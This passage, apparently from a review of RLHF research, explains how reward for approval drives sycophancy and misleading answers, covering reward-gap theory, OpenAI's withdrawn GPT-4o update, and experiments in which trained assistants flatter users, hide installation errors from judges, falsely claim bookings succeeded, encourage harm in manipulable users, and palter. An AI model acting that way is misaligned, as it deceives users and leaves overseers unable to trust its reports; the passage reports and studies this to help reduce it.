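over mixed pairs drawn from the reference policy. If labelers choose the agreeing response 73% of the time in every such pair, the tilt is 1. With unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones equals the tilt. Shapira and colleagues call this difference the mean reward gap.

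The tilt can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of mixed pairs, so a developer who only counted wins would expect a positive tilt, but the tilt is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09.

Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and Shapira and colleagues bound the resulting error. If the probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model is off by two percentage points on average, the reward gap can fall short of the tilt by at most 0.22. A tilt above 0.22 therefore guarantees a positive gap, but with a smaller tilt the gap could have either sign.

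### The covariance that sets the direction

Let A be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The closed-form solution for the ideal policy then gives

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the reference policy's responses. Agreement rises if agreeing responses tend to have the larger weights e^(r/β), and falls if correcting ones do. When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately

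p(1 − p) × reward gap / β

where p is the share of responses that agree before training.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 1 point more than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 3 to 7. At β = 1, training multiplies these odds by e, which gives 54% agreement. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by e², which gives 76%. The table also includes the case where corrections score 1 point more, and a policy that rarely agrees before training.

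| Agreement before training | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 54% | 76% | 99.99% |
| 30% | −1 | 14% | 5% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that a policy confident in its knowledge is largely protected, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. The last row suggests that this protection holds under mild but not strong optimisation.

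When β is small, a much smaller reward gap is enough to raise agreement substantially. A preference of 56 to 44, the size of the largest effects in Anthropic's data, corresponds to a gap of 0.24. At β = 0.1, that gap would raise agreement from 30% to about 83% if nothing else in the reward favoured the correction. Real PPO runs would stop short of these figures.

A few responses with very high scores can make strong optimisation favour the kind of response with the lower average score. Suppose all agreeing responses score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are excellent, score 3. Corrections then average 0.15, well below agreement. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 37%. At β = 0.5, where optimisation is stronger, it falls to 13% because the excellent corrections outweigh the low scores of the rest. Similarly, a few unusually charming agreeing responses with very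 high scores can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. A developer who measures only average scores could therefore miss the effect of strong optimisation.

Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of its responses, and every agreeing response outscores every correction. Picking the highest-scoring of four responses then raises agreement to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

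### Reward gaps in existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues then measured reward gaps with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used prompts from Sharma and colleagues' question-answering tests, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one. For each prompt, they gave the same model two sets of instructions to generate 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The average agreeing response scored higher than the average correcting one on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Challenges produced slightly more positive gaps than suggestions, and the largest reward model did no better than the smaller ones.

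The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, which fits the finding that people and reward models usually, but not reliably, prefer the truth. An average over all prompts can therefore look good even while training makes the model more sycophantic on a third of them.

The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n to responses from a separate supervised model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap, as the theory predicts. Because the gaps came from another model's responses, the result supports using them to forecast such changes. A PPO-trained version of the supervised model was also more sycophantic than the original, but this comparison covers only one pair of released models.

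The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the changes. The two sets of instructions may have affected tone or length as well as agreement, and the researchers didn't control for this. Some prompts also don't contain a false belief, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested cues separately and found a different pattern for opinions. They measured agreement with the user on questions such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. People and reward models each chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, while commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

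### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. They set it just high enough that training can't increase agreement:

λ = β · log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy trained with the penalty is provably the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the example with a uniform gap of 1, the penalty is also 1 and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with a few excellent corrections, the penalty is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 0.5, where training already reduces agreement without it.

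The penalty prevents an increase but does not reduce the existing 30%. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper derives a version with one λ for all prompts, which holds agreement steady only on average.

A larger difficulty is that the training program has to identify which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can support it through selective emphasis. A detector will miss some of these cases, and optimisation will favour the responses it misses. If it misses a fifth of the agreeing responses in the example with a gap of 1, then at β = 0.5 agreement rises from 30% to 49%, and about two-thirds of the agreeing responses are ones the detector misses.

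Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who extracted an agreement signal from a model's internal activations and subtracted it from the reward. This reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. It is not yet known whether such a penalty preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

People who judge responses may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. Chatbot users rate responses to their own prompts, which is a major difference from paid comparisons.

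Unlike a paid labeler, a ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single response to their own message, with no instructions and often nothing to compare it with. Users know better than labelers whether a response met their need. But the response can also flatter them, and those who asked because they didn't know the answer will have more difficulty noticing an error.

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after giving such ratings a larger role. It had released the update over 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

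In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". A second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the change in more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

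A modest change in the weight given to user ratings could have a large effect on how often a model agrees with users. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores corrections 1 point above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 2 points above corrections. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, agreement scores 0.4 points below correction overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points above. For a policy that starts out agreeing 30% of the time, ideal optimization at β = 0.1 would lower that rate to 0.8% in the first case and raise it to 76% in the second.

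OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update:

- Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone. They didn't specifically report sycophancy.

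OpenAI gave more weight to the trial than to the testers and released the update. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. They were a poor check on a model partly trained to earn good ratings, because a response that wins approval by flattery does well in both training and trials.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

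The episode shows that a model can please users in a short trial even if its developer considers it harmful. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because several changes happened together, OpenAI published no measurements that separate them, and the company calls its own diagnosis an early assessment. It also provides little evidence about paid comparisons, which may have been part of the signal that kept sycophancy down. Models trained on PRISM, whose participants rated responses to their own messages, became more sycophantic, which adds some support for concern about user ratings. That experiment did not include a matching model trained on judgements by independent labelers, so the conjecture about who writes the prompt still needs a direct test.

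### Sycophancy before preference training

A rival explanation is that models are already sycophantic before they are trained on any comparisons. People often defer to one another in writing, and a model that imitates conversations could learn to do the same. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning and concluded that the earlier stages of training probably contributed.

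Early evidence conflicts on whether pretraining produces sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models, but that in 2023 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist could not reproduce this in OpenAI's base models. Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that both larger model size and instruction tuning increased sycophancy.

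*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three tests. SycEval counts how often a model abandons right answers to mathematical and medical questions under increasingly forceful objections. An opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues. ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, measures social sycophancy, partly with Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

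| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
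| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised social sycophancy much more, by 27 to 35 points. The largest late increase, on OLMo 3's opinion test, came during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, after preference training had ended.

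Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They calculated the average difference in a model's internal activations between answers that agreed with a user and answers that didn't, then measured how strongly each dataset activated this pattern. Supervised and preference data had broadly similar average scores, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. In all three cases, the four highest-scoring datasets were supervised.

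This part of the evidence is less convincing than the benchmark scores. Adding the pattern to the models' activations made two of them clearly more sycophantic but hardly affected OLMo 3. High-scoring datasets also contained many words such as "glad", "pleased" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect a cheerful tone. In all three families, the preferred responses activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, as the theory of amplification requires.

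The models' developers also departed from the classic pipeline by using DPO or a related method instead of PPO against a learned reward model. Much of the supervised data came from leading models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences could have entered the data indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace this influence.

The answer may also depend on the form of sycophancy. Research cited in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo 2 began deferring to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. In the base models where researchers could measure it, giving up a correct answer after a challenge with no supporting argument was largely absent, but it was present after post-training. SycEval adds arguments and citations to its objections, and a base model may simply continue that text.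 This could explain the high SycEval scores of base models in the table, despite their general resistance to unsupported challenges.

Comparison data only moderately supports the original explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three datasets and assessed whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Earlier studies probably mistook some preference for sensible agreement for a preference for flattery.

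The evidence now suggests that much sycophancy precedes preference training, at least in small open models. This is compatible with the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which training can raise or lower whatever rate of agreement a model starts with. RLHF is still partly responsible when it leaves the behaviour in place. Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but Claude 2 remained sycophantic. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy needs to examine the demonstrations as well as the comparisons.

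### Recent models and their effects on users

Sycophancy remained common in the models tested in 2025. SycEval found it in 58% of cases across versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although this total includes helpful changes from wrong answers to right ones. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev gave models plausible but false mathematical statements to prove, and even the best model went along with 29% of them. Cheng and colleagues found that responses from 11 models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human responses did. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* reports that the models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

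Developers have reported progress since then. Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions than its predecessor. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and both it and OpenAI have since released newer models. The high scores of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 show that the problem persists in recent open models, but results from small models may not hold for the largest commercial ones.

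Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models misled novices trying to solve problems, made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence. In another experiment, talking with such a model made people less willing to help others and more dependent on the model. Lawsuits against OpenAI link its chatbot to deaths, including a teenager's suicide, but these are allegations about individual cases and can't establish how often such harm occurs.

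Users don't always reward sycophancy. In a randomised study by María Victoria Carro (2024), sycophantic answers reduced people's trust in the assistant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* summarises a contrasting finding by Cheng and colleagues, that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about personal relationships. A likely reason for the difference is that users can check a factual answer and discover that the model merely agreed with them. Someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend has usually given only one side of the story and has no answer to check against, so a thumbs-up on that advice mostly shows that they liked hearing it.

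## How reward for approval can produce misleading answers

A policy can also win approval with an answer that only looks correct to its judge. In the standard example, from 2017, a simulated hand seemed to grasp an object because it had moved between the object and the camera.

People use this example to support three claims that need different evidence:

- **Approval rewards looking right.** A judge who can't tell a real grasp from an apparent one rewards both equally.
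- **Training makes outputs more misleading.** Optimisation produces more outputs that look better than they are, or makes wrong outputs harder to recognise.
- **The model intends to deceive.** It represents what the judge will believe, and chooses an output in order to cause a false belief.

The hand's behavior is evidence that approval depends on how behavior looks, and that training can reinforce behavior that only looks successful. Trial and error is enough to explain this result, so it does not show intention. Some movements happened to look like grasping, labelers preferred them, and training made them more common.

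### Persuasion as a substitute for correctness

Let c be the share of a policy's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that judges approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve, known as the false positive rate. Then

approval = c · t + (1 − c) · f

If half the answers are correct and judges approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, overall approval is 60%. If judges instead approve 65% of the wrong ones, overall approval rises to 72.5% without any answer becoming more accurate. To reach the same approval through accuracy alone, the policy would have to raise its share of correct answers from 50% to 81%.

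A reward for approval doesn't distinguish between giving more accurate answers and arguing more convincingly for wrong ones. Which of these training produces depends on what the policy can learn. If the policy can easily find the right answer, accuracy is the natural way to gain approval, but otherwise better arguments for wrong answers may be the only way to gain more of it.

### Judges who see only part of what happens

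Software agents create the same difficulty as the camera, because an agent may run many commands in the background while the person rating it sees only a log or a final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in this situation. In their model, the judge sees an observation, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the option with the higher expected reward under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the judge as having seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good an outcome looks to the judge rather than how good it is.

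In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with error messages suppressed. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried it and hid the error.

An example with invented numbers shows how this rewards concealment. A successful installation is worth 10, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −2. A hidden failure is worse, at −4, because the user doesn't know anything is wrong. The installation works half the time. If the judge believes that a silent log means a hidden failure with probability q, the judge estimates the value of a silent log as −4q.

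| Agent's choice | True average reward | Apparent reward if q = 20% | Apparent reward if q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Install and show errors | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |

Hiding errors appears to be worth 5 − 2q to the agent, which is more than showing them is worth if q is below 50%. The agent therefore learns to conceal its failures from a trusting judge, for whom q is low, but not from a suspicious one.

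Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. They define a policy's overestimation error as the average amount by which its behaviour looks better than it is, counting cases where it looks worse as zero. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and its apparent reward are both higher than those of a comparison policy, which here is the truly best one. At q = 20%, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.6 and the apparent reward from 4 to 4.6.

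The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up true reward to reduce the underestimation error, that is, to avoid looking worse than it is. In another example, the agent installs NumPy, a mathematical library, and a successful installation leaves no message in the log. A judge who suspects that the agent skipped the step gives it a low rating, so the agent learns to print a long, detailed log that the user would prefer not to see.

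Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur when the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Its logic is simple accounting:

apparent reward − true reward = overestimation error − underestimation error

Moving from the policy that is actually best to the one that looks best raises the apparent reward and lowers the true reward. The apparent reward minus the true reward therefore increases, so overestimation must rise, underestimation must fall, or both. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same comparisons.

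The judge in the CUDA example stays mistaken because their belief doesn't change with the agent's behaviour. Once the agent hides every failure, a silent log always means a failure, and a judge who knew this would rate it correctly. Lang and colleagues consider such a judge unrealistic and suggest that developers could model what judges believe and correct for it. With a simulated judge, this produced the best policy in three of four tests. It failed in a version of the CUDA example, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from comparisons which the judge would prefer.

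The theorem strongly supports the claim that rewarding approval means rewarding answers that look right, since the judge in the proof reasons more consistently than real people do. But the theorem describes the best possible policy under a given reward, and the examples have only a few possible actions, so neither shows how often training a language model leads to the same result.

### An experiment with hurried judges

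In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward for approval produces misleading answers when the judges are people. They used two tasks with known answers so they could compare what the judges approved with what was correct.

In the question-answering task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in the dataset, 34 per problem on average. The policies had 7 billion parameters and went through supervised fine-tuning and then PPO, with three different rewards:

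- for question answering, a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments
- also for question answering, a general reward model trained on the votes of chatbot users
- for programming, whether the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem

The programming reward imitated how people evaluate programs. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

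For the main study, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people through Upwork to judge answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge programs. Those judging answers had three minutes for each and could see the passage. Those judging programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

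| Setting | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the higher approval came from people's mistakes. Because Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, a change in which questions it answered correctly can't explain the increase in those rates.

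The question-answering judges had three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. Before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing.

Wen and colleagues read the outputs to find out why. The question-answering policy invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its false evidence, including made-up statistics, was more convincing. The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. Judges found the code hard to follow and relied on their own tests, which wrong programs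 often passed.

Judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, which means the averages weren't produced by a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore responsible, rather than PPO itself.

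### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work, but found serious problems when they examined its code. They describe them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the 2026 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The reward models for question answering were given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument without the story, so they could assess whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether the story supported it. The policy received only the start of the story, because the training program cut it off after fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it found that about 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

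Under these conditions, the policy had little chance of becoming more accurate. When the critics repeated the original training with the general reward model, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the formula for approval, c stayed near one half, so the policy could earn a higher reward only through persuasion.

The critics then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Their appendix instead gives 36% and 70%, so the exact gain is unclear, but it is large either way.

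The critics had changed several things at once, so they also ran the new set-up with the old restrictions on access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows that access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. In their repetition of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this run it did not. The change of model or the written reasoning must explain this difference, and the critics did not test the two separately.

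The correction covers only part of the original study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain a policy with the task-specific reward model, the setting in which false positives rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, but they found that its training program cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

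The corrected run can't show whether the policy's remaining errors became more convincing, because it has no human verdicts. If the share of wrong answers that people approved had risen from 41% to 65% while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong and approved would have fallen from 21% to 18%. Users would have received fewer convincing errors, but the remaining errors would have been harder to catch on average.

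Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a judge with too little time to check a long text against every answer. They also pointed out that many developers cut off long inputs to save computation. The critics object that the paper mentioned neither restriction, and that judges in the earlier research it drew on had other ways to check an argument.

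The reply is reasonable for the reward model, although Wen's human judges could search the passage. It is much less convincing for the policy, because a judge's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer. The experiment still shows that a policy can learn to mislead people when it is rewarded for plausibility on questions it usually can't answer correctly, and deployed models do face such questions. But the question-answering results are poor evidence of how RLHF works when the policy has the information it needs. The programming results are less affected, but they need to be repeated with complete problems.

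The critics accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. They consider this proven in practice for user feedback, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. They treat the extent of its effect on training with paid labelers' judgements as a separate question.

### Feedback from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Because users rarely compare two responses, they used an algorithm that learns from individual responses marked good or bad.

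In one setting, simulated users asked the assistant to book a flight or other service, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It sometimes discouraged the user from booking, for instance by questioning a trip to New York in bad weather, or continued the conversation as if nothing had gone wrong. The model had already been through safety training, yet it learned what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

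In another setting, users told the assistant about a temptation such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to responses that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the others appropriate advice.

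Ordinary testing can easily miss such targeting. If one user in 50 is gameable, a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users.

Two attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success:

- Mixing in safety data did little to reduce it, even when such data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence.
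- Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at recognising.

Tests on other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also produced harmful behaviour. The study's main weakness is that its users weren't real. The researchers designed them to reward bad conduct, and they concede that one of their four settings, in which a harmful action leads to a good experience and better ratings, is unrealistic. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common such users are. The results also apply less to paid labelers, because a model usually knows nothing about the labeler who will judge its response, so it can't adapt to that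 person's weaknesses.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Users often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this timing matters. Their main setting is an online shop where the assistant can see each product's features but the customer sees at most the price, so a customer who wants a television with 8K resolution has to ask the assistant which models have it.

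In the version called RLHF, the feedback came at the end of the conversation. In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the feedback came only after a language model had simulated the customer's decision and its outcome, such as buying a television that turned out not to have 8K resolution. In both versions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the feedback in place of people.

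A false claim can raise the customer's expectations, but it can't change whether the television has 8K. Once the feedback takes the outcome into account, the assistant gains nothing by creating false expectations. This holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, as long as its errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

To measure the true benefit to the customer, Liang and colleagues gave 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, they divided the lowest price of any suitable option by the price the customer paid. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true benefit fell below zero. They then had 200 people use assistants trained in each way:

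| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants led to different outcomes but received almost identical ratings straight after the conversation, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. This is good evidence that training on immediate approval can produce an assistant that misleads real people, although the approval used in training came from a language model rather than from people.

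The remedy suits shopping because a simulator can easily check whether a product has a feature. The results of career or medical advice may take years to appear, and they depend on much besides the advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

### Claims that stop following beliefs

An assistant that falsely says a television has 8K may no longer have the correct information, or it may have it and not report it. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the models from the shopping experiment to distinguish these two cases. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to say the opposite.

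They asked the model a multiple-choice question about each product and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. They compared this with what the assistant told the customer. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and close to 1 if they are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score 0, because r would be −1.

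For instance, a model might believe that four televisions have 8K with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. If it says that the first two have 8K and the other two don't, the index is 0.01. If it says that the third also has 8K, the index rises to 0.35, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

After training on immediate feedback, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers also counted how often the assistant claimed that a product had the feature the customer wanted:

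| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model's beliefs changed less than its claims, so confusion about the product alone does not explain most of these false claims.

Training also increased paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An investment adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risk. With the other misleading techniques held equal, paltering in a response lowered the customer's true benefit by an average of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards, when the drop was larger than for any of the other techniques. Labelers won't detect a misleading selection of facts by checking each sentence for errors.

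Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, increased by 57.8% in the shop, where training had rewarded it, but by only 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant. The behavior carried over only partly to other tasks. A language model classified the answers, and people often disagreed about what counted as misleading in these ways, so small differences should be treated with caution.

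### Whether the model intends to deceive

A gap between a model's belief and its claim doesn't establish that the model intends to mislead. Liang and colleagues measured belief by the model's answer to a question in another format. Their result shows that the model had information it didn't use in its reply to the customer. A policy that had learned to say yes to every customer would show the same gap, without representing what the customer would come to believe.

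Reasoning written before a response might be better evidence. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write private notes before replying to users with problems such as addiction. In these notes, the model often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user, and almost always justified this as for the user's own good. In rare cases it openly stated a harmful aim.

The intention described in such notes may not be what produced the response, because written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its response. Williams and colleagues saw signs of this. The notes consistently justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The model hadn't written such notes during training, so they may have been after-the-fact justifications for behaviour it had already learned. The researchers decline to draw a firm conclusion.

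Wen and colleagues used a detector to look for signs of deception in the model's internal activations. The detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger, but it did little better than chance at spotting wrong programs from their own RLHF-trained programming policy. The policy may have had no internal state corresponding to deception, or it may have had one that the detector missed.

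The word "deception" adds to the confusion because it has more than one meaning. Lang and colleagues define it as a systematic tendency to cause false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, with or without awareness of doing so. Both the simulated hand and the booking assistant were deceptive by this definition. Someone who reserves the word for deliberate acts can accept the same results and still deny that either model deceived anyone.

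When judges can't check an answer, rewarding their approval rewards the answer for looking right. In several experiments, training made outputs more misleading, most clearly where judges gave feedback before the outcome was known or where the policy had little chance of being right. It is still unknown how much this happens when well-informed labelers train a policy that can find the answer. None of the experiments establishes an intention to deceive. With or without such an intention, a developer's first remedy is to give judges more time, more of the record, or tools that help them find errors, so that a wrong answer gets less approval.

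## AI feedback, assisted judging and checkable rewards as substitutes

More time and better tools can help labelers but make every comparison more expensive, so developers have looked for substitutes for unaided human judgement. A language model can compare responses in place of a labeler, a second model can point out errors to whoever is judging, and on some tasks a program can check the answer.

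### Constitutional AI

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the comparisons and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. An influential early version came from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model judge harm by applying 16 written principles, which they called a constitution. The procedure has five steps:

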